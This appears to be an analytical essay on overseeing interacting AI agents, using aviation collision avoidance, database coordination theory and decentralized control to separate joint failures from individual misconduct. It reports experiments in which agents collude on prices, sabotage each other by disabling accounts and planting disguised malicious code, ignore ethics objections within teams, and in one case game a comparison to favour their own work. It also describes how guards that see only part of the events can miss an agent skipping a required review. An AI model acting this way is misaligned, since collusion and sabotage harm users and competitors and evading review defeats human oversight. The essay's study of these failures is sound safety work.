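# Overseeing interacting autonomous agents when each one's actions are individually acceptable

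## Actions that pass alone and fail together

The simplest way to oversee an autonomous agent is to check each action it proposes and block any that looks unsafe. But when several agents work in the same place, every action can pass its check while the combination causes harm. Aviation engineers have dealt for decades with a version of this problem that can arise with only two aircraft.

Suppose two airliners are flying toward each other at the same altitude, and a collision warning device aboard each one tells the pilot to climb. The warning comes 25 seconds before they would meet. Each pilot takes five seconds to react, then pulls up at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. These are the planning figures that EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, gives for altitudes between roughly 5,000 and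 10,000 feet. By the time the two would meet, a climbing aircraft has gained about 460 feet. If the other one had held level, that would be plenty, since the device aims for 350 feet at that altitude. But the other one has gained 460 feet too. The vertical distance between them, for each pair of choices, works out like this:

| | Other aircraft holds level | Other aircraft climbs | Other aircraft descends |
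|---|---|---|---|
| **Holds level** | 0 ft | 460 ft | 460 ft |
| **Climbs** | 460 ft | 0 ft | 920 ft |
| **Descends** | 460 ft | 920 ft | 0 ft |

If each aircraft's action is checked on the assumption that the other stays level, climbing and descending both pass, and only holding level fails. This gives four pairs of passing actions, but in two of them the aircraft both climb or both descend and end up at the same height. The guide warns that without coordination, two advisories in the same vertical direction could "induce a collision".

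An *individual check* tests one agent's action without taking account of what the other agents are doing. It may include an assumption about them, as the check above assumes that the other aircraft is in level flight, but the assumption stays the same whatever they actually do. A *joint property* is a requirement on the combination of several agents' actions, such as two aircraft staying apart. A *joint failure* is a breach of a joint property when every action passed its individual check. For two agents, let C₁(a₁) and C₂(a₂) mean that each agent's action passes its own check, and let P(a₁, a₂) mean that the pair satisfies the joint property. A joint failure is a pair of actions for which C₁ and C₂ hold and P does not. If either action fails its own check, the failure is an ordinary one, even though more than one agent is involved.

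### The layers of air safety

Aviation does not leave the joint property to one safeguard. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a review from Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describe three layers. The first is airspace design and flight planning. Eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones, for example, which removes many head-on conflicts before anyone takes off. Air traffic control is the second layer: a controller watches the traffic and tells pilots to turn, climb or wait. In less structured airspace, such as the surroundings of an airport without a control tower, pilots do this job themselves by looking out of the window. The third layer is collision avoidance by equipment on board, for conflicts that have got through the other two. (EUROCONTROL, which draws its boundaries a little differently, notes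 that after the third layer there is still providence.)

Air traffic control, the second layer, is a *central check* because a controller sees many aircraft at once and can rule on their combined movements. Onboard equipment, the third layer, is a *distributed check* because each aircraft works out advice for its own pilot. Its designers wanted it to keep working when the ground made a mistake, so it relies on no ground system. It does rely on the other aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers interrogations with identity and altitude. In 2006, the transponder of a business jet over Brazil stopped working without its crew noticing. The collision avoidance system of an oncoming Boeing 737 could not detect the jet, the two aircraft collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died.

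### The last minute before a collision

Most large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Engineers call the aircraft receiving the advice the *ownship* and the aircraft it must avoid the *intruder*, whether or not the intruder is where it should be. TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the pilot to look for the other aircraft and get ready, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. If the danger persists, it issues a *resolution advisory* 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is an instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its *sense* is its direction, up or down. An advisory to stop climbing has a down sense, even though the aircraft does not descend.

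TCAS picks an advisory in two steps. First, it projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, compares a standard climb with a standard descent, and chooses the sense (up or down) that gives more vertical distance at the closest approach. Then it selects the mildest advisory of that sense that still gives enough distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft receiving the advisory is climbing, the chosen sense is down, and the required distance is 400 feet. Limiting or stopping the climb would not give enough distance, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS advises that rather than a descent at 2,500 feet per minute. The calculation repeats every second, and later advisories can strengthen, weaken or reverse the first.

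When both aircraft carry such a system, they must also end up with opposite senses, so one sends the other a short radio message that rules out the incompatible direction. This is a *coordination protocol*, a set of fixed rules and messages by which agents arrive at compatible actions. It is needed in a minority of encounters. In those that EUROCONTROL analysed, both aircraft received an advisory 16% of the time, and only one did 80% of the time. But in simulation studies that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both pilots complied.

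Figures like these require a definition of failure that a computer can apply. The usual one is the *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. This definition lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point. It is also deliberately broad. Katz and colleagues give an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision, so engineers can count the more common event and use it to estimate how often collisions occur.

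### Written rules and a table of scores

TCAS was developed in response to a series of accidents. The airline industry began looking for an onboard collision-avoidance system in 1955. The next year two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, but the technology of the time was not good enough to build one. A collision over San Diego in 1978 killed 144 and led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start developing TCAS. Another over Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 82, and Congress then made the system compulsory. The American requirement took effect at the end of 1993 and Europe's in 2000. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic worldwide grew about eightfold while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly one hundred, to around one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS contributed to that fall, as did better radar, procedures and training.

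By the 2000s, the weak point of TCAS was that it consisted of if-then rules that experts had written and adjusted by hand. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to foresee. As traffic grew denser, TCAS gave pilots more and more unnecessary alerts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) quotes James Kuchar, who calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid".

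The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules about which way to go with a table of scores that a computer works out in advance. For the versions that give vertical advice, each entry describes a situation by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft are no longer apart horizontally. For every such situation s and every possible advisory a, the table holds an expected cost J(s, a). A probabilistic model of flight supplies the chance T(s′ | s, a) that situation s′ comes next, given that pilots respond after varying delays and that aircraft speed up or slow down unpredictably. The designers set the immediate costs c(s, a): a very large one for a collision, and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer then starts at the moment of collision and works backward in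 time, a method known as dynamic programming, filling in

J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the situations that could come next and the minimum over the advisories available there. In flight, the onboard computer has only an uncertain estimate of the situation. It averages the scores over the situations it might be in, weighted by probability, adds some costs for conditions the table leaves out, and gives the advisory with the lowest total. "No advisory" is one of the options. When the two aircraft are nearly level with each other and there is still time, it is often the best one, because waiting shows whether the intruder will end up above or below.

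The transition model treats the intruder as accelerating at random around its present course, rather than as a second decision-maker with its own score table. The table is therefore a very refined check on each aircraft individually, but two aircraft using it alone could in principle both be told to climb. Even with this better individual check, the aircraft still need a coordination message, which prevents the conflict by adding a large penalty to every incompatible advisory when the scores are looked up.

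### How far ACAS Xa has entered service

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, has passed most of its formal approval steps and is only starting to enter service. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* added it to the UN aviation agency's standards from November 2022. In Europe, the rule on EUR-Lex (2025) requires turbine-powered aeroplanes above 5,700 kg, or with room for more than 19 passengers, to carry either version 7.1 of the older TCAS logic or ACAS Xa. When EUROCONTROL published its guide in April 2025, some components still lacked approval and there was no known date for the first equipped aircraft to fly in Europe. By May 2026, an article on the International Federation of Airworthiness site reported that the American regulator had approved ACAS X and that commercial aircraft already carried it. At least 25,000 aircraft use TCAS, and Katz and colleagues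 expect both systems to be in use together for a long time.

The United States has not yet decided whether to make ACAS X compulsory. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and fitting it to existing ones. It had never recommended this before, according to The Air Current. A bill in Congress would only have the FAA set up a committee to study a requirement for ACAS Xa, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section*. The NTSB's chairwoman was still pressing for action in July (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Lawmakers reached an agreement in principle in November, but it concerns ADS-B In, different equipment that receives the position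 broadcasts of nearby aircraft (Noëth, 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*).

### What an overseer of AI agents can use

This record is useful to someone overseeing a group of AI agents partly because the joint property is precise. Two engineers with the positions of both aircraft will agree on whether a near mid-air collision took place. That is why engineers have been able to measure TCAS, tune ACAS X and argue about both with numbers. For AI agents that share a codebase or a market, defining an equally clear property may be a large part of the work.

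The agents also decide for themselves, with no central computer issuing the advisories, and pilots sometimes ignore the advisories they get. The agents are not identical, since aircraft in American airspace may use any of three generations of TCAS or ACAS Xa, and each system has to cooperate with the rest. Someone overseeing several companies' AI agents, some of them out of date, faces a similar problem.

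Failures are also public, because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every resolution advisory, and regulators and researchers can collect the advisories and look for problems. Engineers learned this way that version 7.0 of TCAS had a flaw. If two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically while both climbed or both descended, because one crew was not following its advisory, the system failed to reverse the other crew's instruction. The flaw contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, and EUROCONTROL counts eight more such events in European airspace in the following five years. Version 7.1 fixed the flaw and also dropped the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", after a study found 15 cases in French airspace over two years in which pilots had done the opposite of what it meant. The published standards include the decision logic, as pseudocode for TCAS and as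 program code for ACAS X, so outsiders can look for faults before they cause an accident.

The comparison has limits. Only a handful of advisories are available to an aircraft in the last half-minute, its motion follows known physics, and its pilot has strong reason to want the protocol to work. An AI agent can send a message, edit a file or spend money, and its goals may conflict with those of the agents around it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to show what joint failures look like among such agents. How much of aviation's practice (the stated property, the coordination protocol, the proofs and the search for failures) still works for them, and what must replace the rest?

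## Telling a joint failure from one agent's misconduct

When a group of agents causes harm, the group as a whole is not always at fault. Often one agent did something it should not have done, and the ordinary remedy of blocking that action would have worked. An overseer can tell the two situations apart in three steps:

1. List what each agent did, including any duty it neglected.
2. Take the actions one at a time. Suppose that all the other agents had behaved as expected, and ask whether this action would then have been acceptable.
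3. If an action fails, the failure is at least partly that agent's misconduct. Call the failure joint only if every action passes and the harm happened anyway.

By this test, the two airliners that both climb are a joint failure, because either climb would have been safe if the other aircraft had stayed level. Suppose instead that their warning devices had coordinated, and one pilot had climbed despite an instruction to descend. The aircraft would have flown the same paths, but that pilot's climb would fail the test.

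The verdict depends heavily on what "as expected" means. The overseer has to work out from instructions, rules and normal practice what each agent could count on from the others, ideally before anything goes wrong. Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about this. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can support several plausible accounts of which step went wrong, because there may be several valid ways to do the task. If two reviewers apply the test and reach different verdicts, they should first compare what each expected of the agents.

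### Causing a harm and being at fault

Another approach is to ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular agent. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording and reconstructing what groups of agents do, turns this into a measurement. Investigators replay the recorded run with a set S of agents silenced, leaving the rest free to adapt, and calculate

v(S) = P(harm) − P(harm | S silenced).

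A faithful replay reproduces the harm almost every time, so v(S) is roughly the probability that silencing S prevents it. Sometimes silencing all the agents prevents the harm, but silencing any one of them alone does not. Each agent can then truthfully say that the harm would have happened without it.

Replaying events without one agent's action can show whether that action caused the outcome, but it does not settle who was at fault. With the two climbing airliners, removing either climb prevents the collision, so each pilot is a cause of it even though neither did anything wrong. With an overloaded computer system, removing one of many users changes almost nothing, so no single user is a cause. Both can be joint failures, yet the replay gives opposite results. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds an agent responsible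 if a different strategy of its own could have prevented the outcome, and its example is a crash in which nobody brakes. That definition does not settle fault either, because each airline pilot could have prevented the collision by staying level but had good reason to climb.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that tracing an outcome to its cause is mostly a matter of record keeping for a single agent. With several agents, some outcomes have no single point of failure. An overseer who insists on finding a culprit in such cases will blame an agent more or less arbitrarily.

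### A flooded queue and a drained reserve

The clearest recent example of a joint failure comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments Anthropic ran with its Claude models. In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

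An agent with a job to run will naturally ask again after a refusal. If the others had asked only occasionally, one persistent agent would probably have got its job through without doing much damage. Its action is therefore acceptable on its own, but only barely, because 30 requests a second is a lot for any agent. If the operator had published a limit, such as one request a second, every agent would have been breaking it, and the flood would count as many separate acts of misconduct. Anthropic mentions no such limit, so this is close to a pure joint failure.

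The agents flooded the queue together partly because they were alike. Anthropic observes that copies of a model in similar circumstances often make the same choice where people would make different ones. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a shared computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. A check on one agent based on the assumption that the others will act moderately will be wrong whenever they all reason their way to the same immoderate choice. Asking "what if everyone did this?" would catch the flood of requests, but it would not help the two airliners, because they started at the same altitude and collide whenever both do the same thing.

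Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, produced a similar failure in a more controlled setting. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) played electricity users who shared an energy reserve, generated a surplus by day and needed power at night. Each was told to keep its own supply going, with no mention of preserving the reserve, and none could communicate or see what the others withdrew. The reserve refilled fastest at a moderate level, so running it down slowed its recovery.

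The researchers kept demand the same and varied only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models preserved the reserve when the maximum refill covered demand, but ran it down when demand exceeded the maximum refill by 10% or 20%. In the 20% condition, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill, and by rounds 5 to 7 the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The same agents received worse service in later rounds.

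The agents could have avoided this. The researchers calculated that four purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to later rounds. The agents were therefore short-sighted, and each withdrawal could be called a mistake. But by simple arithmetic, one agent in the 20% condition could have met its full demand and the reserve could still have been sustained if the other three had cut theirs by about a quarter. Nobody had told any of the agents to cut back, so a full withdrawal broke no rule and went against no expectation.

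### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic's pricing experiment is harder to classify as a joint failure or one agent's misconduct. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have reason to undercut one another until prices are close to cost.

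When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Each agent that joined in was clearly guilty of misconduct, because proposing a minimum price to competitors is unacceptable even if they are all competing honestly.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they could still see a public board of listings and used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Shops routinely match their competitors' advertised prices, and this pulls prices down when the competitors are trying to undercut each other. It does harm when everyone matches and nobody undercuts. If it is acceptable for an agent to look at public prices and copy them, this was a joint failure.

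A stricter standard might forbid a seller from using its price to signal that it will hold steady if the others do. An overseer would then have to examine why an agent chose its price, and the same listing could pass or fail depending on the reason. Whoever sends agents to market has to choose between these standards, because the test doesn't determine which one to use. The problem is also not limited to Claude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research on pricing algorithms going back to 2020, and more recent studies in which language models colluded or divided up a market without being told to.

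### Three agents and one backend

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had incompatible goals from the start. Three copies of a Claude model each had to convert the same Python backend (the server side of an application) to a programming language different from the others', and at first none knew about the other two. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed the agents over four hours.

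All the models soon assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and noted that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

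Converting the backend passes the test for each agent, since that was its job, and so does overwriting another agent's version before knowing that the other agent exists. Up to this point there is a small joint failure, and the people who gave the three incompatible instructions are responsible for it. The sabotage fails the test and is individual misconduct, although the instructions provoked it. The other agents were carrying out their own instructions, as one would expect, and disabling another agent's account is not an acceptable response to that.

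An overseer needs both findings. The three agents would have kept overwriting one another's work if the overseer had only blocked the sabotage, and fixing only the instructions would have left them inclined to sabotage the next agent that got in their way. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses real incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which agents coordinated without permission or each carried out part of a harmful job.

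### Teams in which nobody owns the safety goal

Agents that share a goal can also do harm together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting projects based on American enforcement cases. The other two were software projects: a news recommender that could get more views by promoting misinformation, and a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

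With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting projects, an AI grader scored single agents 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that difference came from single agents refusing the work more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

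In one project, a bank wanted more profit from lending and pointed out that poorer customers and some minority groups paid more in fees. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested better loan products and financial education instead. But a team of agents recommended looking for postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

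The team members who projected revenue or searched the web did nothing unacceptable, as long as someone else was considering whether the plan was fair. Some members did consider this and objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. However, one agent wrote the final proposal, and a check of that document alone should have rejected it. Much of this was therefore ordinary misconduct, though an overseer who looked only at the separate pieces of work could easily have missed it.

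The software teams in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) come closer to a joint failure. A manager agent divided each project into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The team had to build a sepsis program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible, so the experiment measured how the agents traded lives against money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else was discharged.

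Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview copies caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by a single copy. Each coder tended to keep to its own part. Compared with single agents, the teams less often tested the finished program on real data and less often noticed that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead.

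To see how much diffusion of responsibility explains, the researchers compared all five Claude models they had tested. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a fix reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of it. The researchers did not assign the behaviors at random, so this does not prove that they caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker explanation on the news recommender, where the same calculation accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be chance.

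By the diagnostic, writing a sound module is acceptable if someone else is checking the whole program. Nobody on these teams had that job, so every coder could pass while the program failed. The exceptions are coders that saw the program missing patients and argued that this did not need fixing. Even a coder that said nothing is hard to judge, because, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, sticking to one's assigned part is usually sensible, and an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work creates dangers of its own. The instructions have to say what a coder should do about a problem outside its part. (Putting one coder in charge of the safety of the whole, with a written safety document, recovered most of the loss.)

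### Whether the arrangement matters more than the models

If agents that behave well alone do worse in a team, the team's structure may need attention. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) defend an extreme version of this view in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that safety depends on interaction topology, meaning which agents see one another's output, in what order, and who makes the final decision. They say the models' size and alignment can strengthen or weaken topology's effects but do not change their basic character.

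Their experiment used 5,760 invented loan applications and four agents with fixed roles: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents assessed each application one after another, and each saw the earlier agents' opinions. With a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 36% to 95% depending only on the speaking order. When the four agents instead judged independently and a fifth combined their opinions, speaking order no longer mattered, but the small model approved 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. The four agents and their instructions had not changed, so the arrangement can change the outcome.

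But the same experiment shows that the model matters too. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates shrank from 59 points to 22. The larger model's group also no longer approved nearly everyone. It approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones. Bajaj and colleagues reply that larger models agree with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never correct an early mistake. This is a fair concern, since speaking order still moved the result by 22 points. However, all the models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and approval rates can't be used to judge safety until someone specifies what the right rate is.

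A better test of the claim is to fix the arrangement and change the model. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, using pairs of agents in which one could delegate to the other. The second agent carried out between 4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 78% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the tasks in full. Four of the six models did more harm in pairs than alone, but the delegating agent was also under pressure to finish the job, which may explain part of the increase. Claude and Kimi-K2.5 did less harm in pairs, though the difference for Kimi-K2.5 was only two tasks.

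Srinivasan and colleagues also kept the same team of nine and changed the model. The table shows how many points of safety score each model lost by working as a team instead of alone:

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The numbers within each column differ too much for the arrangement alone to have decided the outcome. Better models did not solve the problem either, since Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest loss on one task and the smallest on the other. An overseer could not have predicted either column from tests of a single agent or from the other column.

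Shen and colleagues varied the structure more widely, sampling 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none. They found that structure made little difference to the ethics gap. Changing the model from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged on the recommender. They found no comparable gap with OpenAI's models, but this is not necessarily reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

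Together, these results support Bajaj and colleagues' advice to test the whole group in more than one arrangement, but not the stronger claim that the models are secondary. Changing a model is as good a reason to repeat the tests as changing the group's structure.

Anthropic's backend experiment is the best evidence that newer models can handle conflict better. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents realized that the others simply had different instructions, removed their malicious code, apologized and asked for a human to step in. Capability alone doesn't explain the truces, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter by comparing the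 performance of the three versions. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losers accepted the result and gave up the task their users had set.

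## Deciding whether separate checks can enforce a joint property

After a joint failure, the obvious remedy is to tighten the individual checks, and sometimes this works. But for some joint properties, no set of individual checks is enough, and it helps to know this before spending months trying to design one.

Let A₁ be the set of actions that agent 1's check permits, and A₂ the set that agent 2's check permits. Neither check depends on what the other agent does, so together they permit every pair of actions in A₁ × A₂. They enforce the joint property only if all of those pairs satisfy it.

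Suppose the two airliners from the opening example are again level at the same altitude, but with 20 seconds left instead of 25. After the same five-second delay, an aircraft that accelerates vertically at a quarter of g takes 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and covers 39 feet. It covers another 297 feet in the remaining 11.9 seconds, for a total of about 336 feet. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they end up 672 feet apart vertically, but if both make the same maneuver, they remain at the same altitude. If each can climb, stay level or descend, there are nine pairs of actions. The three pairs in which both aircraft do the same thing are unsafe, and the other six are safe.

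Individual checks can allow at most two of the six safe pairs. If an action is in both A₁ and A₂, both aircraft might choose it, so the sets cannot overlap. The best way to divide three actions is to give two to one aircraft and one to the other, which allows two pairs.

| Aircraft 1 may | Aircraft 2 may | Safe pairs allowed | Unsafe pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do anything | Do anything | 6 | 3 |
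| Climb or descend | Climb or descend | 2 | 2 |
| Climb or stay level | Descend | 2 | 0 |
| Climb | Descend | 1 | 0 |

Adding options doesn't help. With ten altitudes instead of three, the best division allows 25 of the 90 safe pairs, which is a smaller share. If both aircraft run the same check, as copies of one product would, A₁ and A₂ are identical and the check can't safely permit any action. The aircraft need different roles to get even one safe pair. To keep all six safe pairs available with three altitudes, one aircraft has to announce its choice so that the other can avoid it.

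A quicker version of the test needs no counting. It takes two acceptable joint plans and swaps one agent's part between them. For example, two aircraft can avoid a collision if aircraft 1 climbs and aircraft 2 descends, or the reverse. Swapping aircraft 2's part gives a plan in which both climb, which is unsafe. Any individual checks that permit both good plans also permit this bad one. If swapping never turns good plans into a bad one, the safe pairs form a product, and individual checks can enforce the property without forbidding anything safe. Two agents that edit unrelated files pass this test. Two agents that each restart one of a pair of backup servers fail it, because either server can restart now and the other later, but both can't restart now.

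An overseer can always make individual checks safe by forbidding enough actions, so the practical question is how much useful behavior this would rule out. The answer also depends on two facts that the product test leaves out, which are that agents act repeatedly and that they usually see some of what the others do. Researchers in databases and industrial control have worked out what happens in those cases, and their results are precise enough to use here.

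### Shared data and invariant confluence

A large database often keeps copies of the same data on several servers. It runs much faster if each server can accept changes without coordinating with the others, but two changes that are fine separately may conflict. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out exactly when servers can skip this coordination.

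An *invariant* is a requirement that the data must always meet, such as "no two employees have the same ID". Each server separately checks every transaction (a group of changes) against its own copy of the data and refuses it if the result would break the invariant there. Later the servers merge their copies. The transactions are *invariant confluent* if merging can never cause a violation. That is, whenever two servers start from a common state and reach states D₁ and D₂ through valid steps, the merged state D₁ ⊔ D₂ is also valid.

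The theorem is that servers can keep all copies valid without coordinating, while still answering every request and eventually agreeing with one another, if and only if the transactions are invariant confluent. The "if" half holds because each server can check its own copy, and merging valid copies gives a valid result. For the "only if" half, suppose that two valid states merge into an invalid one, and that the servers lose their connection while each receives the transactions that lead to one of those states. Neither server can detect what the other is doing, so both accept. When the connection comes back, they must either merge into an invalid state or stay different forever, whatever software they run.

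Whether servers need to coordinate depends on both the invariant and the operation. If one server adds Stan with ID 5 while another adds Mary with ID 5, each copy is valid, but the merged copy has a duplicate ID. If any unused ID will do, each server can assign IDs from its own range without clashes. Deleting employees can't create duplicate IDs, but it can break a rule that the company has at least one employee if two servers each delete a different one of the last two. Adding an employee to a department is safe without coordination, but deleting a department isn't, because another server may be adding someone to it at the same time.

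AI agents that write code together run into similar problems. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents gave their branch the same name, they had the same problem as Stan and Mary, and a rule that each agent puts its own number in the name would have prevented the clash without any messages. Deleting a function is like deleting a department. If one agent removes an unused function while another adds a call to it on a separate branch, both branches pass their tests but the merged program fails. This requires a central check, in which someone runs the tests again after the merge.

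Coordinating everything is slow, though it may seem simpler. In one of Bailis and colleagues' measurements, servers processed more than 12 million small transactions per second without coordination and about 1.1 million with locks. If servers in Virginia and Oregon have to agree on each change to the same item, the delay in sending messages limits them to about 12 changes per second. Coordination is also often unnecessary. Ten of the twelve invariants in TPC-C, a standard test that imitates order processing, are invariant confluent. A prototype that used this fact processed new orders 25 times as fast as the best earlier result.

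The theorem assumes that developers know the transactions in advance and have written down every invariant they care about. Bailis and colleagues warn that the analysis protects only the stated invariants. The theorem also assumes that a server may refuse a transaction only when its own copy would become invalid. A server that refused more transactions might avoid coordinating, so a negative result is a reason to look for a different operation, as with the ID ranges. For AI agents, the first assumption is harder to meet. It is realistic when their tools limit them to a known list of operations, but much less so when they can run any command.

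### Co-observability and what each guard can see

The database theorem is about servers that have no information about each other until they merge, but guards attached to AI agents will often observe part of what happens elsewhere. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives a result from control theory for this case. It considers a system that produces a sequence of events, a global rule about which sequences are legal, and several supervisors. Each supervisor can observe only certain events and can block only certain events. An event goes ahead unless some supervisor blocks it.

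The supervisors can enforce the rule exactly, stopping every illegal step and no legal one, if and only if the rule is *controllable* and *co-observable*. A rule is controllable if an event that no supervisor can block never turns a legal sequence into an illegal one. It is co-observable if, whenever a blockable event would be illegal, at least one supervisor that can block it can tell from its own observations that it is illegal.

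The formal definition, which Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, restate for two supervisors, resembles the swap test. Write P₁(s) for the part of a sequence s that supervisor 1 sees, and P₂(s) for the part that supervisor 2 sees. For an event σ that both can block, co-observability fails if there are legal sequences s, s′ and s″ such that

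P₁(s) = P₁(s′) and P₂(s) = P₂(s″),

where σ is legal after s′ and after s″, but possible and illegal after s. Supervisor 1 has to allow σ in case s′ has happened, and supervisor 2 has to allow it in case s″ has happened. If s has happened instead, σ gets through.

A simplified version of an example in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, by Tripakis and Rudie, shows how this could happen with an AI agent. The agent may deploy its software once, but needs a human review before it deploys again. One guard sees only deployments and another sees only reviews, and either can block a deployment. The agent deploys, skips the review and tries to deploy again. The deployment guard can't tell whether a review has taken place. The review guard can tell that none has, but not whether this is the first deployment, which doesn't need one. The second deployment goes ahead unless a guard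 is willing to block legal deployments too. A central overseer who saw both deployments and reviews would stop it immediately, and so would the deployment guard if someone told it about reviews.

Rudie and Willems showed that a computer can test for co-observability in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably as the system gets larger. Building the supervisors is harder, and no polynomial-time method works in general. If the test fails, the natural response is to let the supervisors communicate. But in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a history of the field by one of its founders and two colleagues, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) report that designing these messages has proved extremely difficult, because what the agents decide and what they need to tell each other are interdependent. They also admit that the wider theory has had few realistic industrial applications, partly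 because engineers lack good software for it.

The result also requires a finite model of everything the system can do. Nobody has such a model of a language-model agent with access to a computer, although someone could write one for a narrow part of its work, such as approvals and deployments. The basic theory assumes that events happen one at a time and that supervisors see them immediately. If each aircraft instantly learned which way the other had chosen to go, the one that chose second could always avoid a conflict. The theory does not cover two aircraft that choose at the same moment, before either message arrives. If a system fails the test, stricter separate supervisors may still keep it legal, but they would block some legal behavior.

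An overseer can use the idea of co-observability by asking, for each forbidden step, which guard could block it and whether that guard would know to do so. This requires a list of permissions but no automata theory.

### Logs that cannot settle what happened

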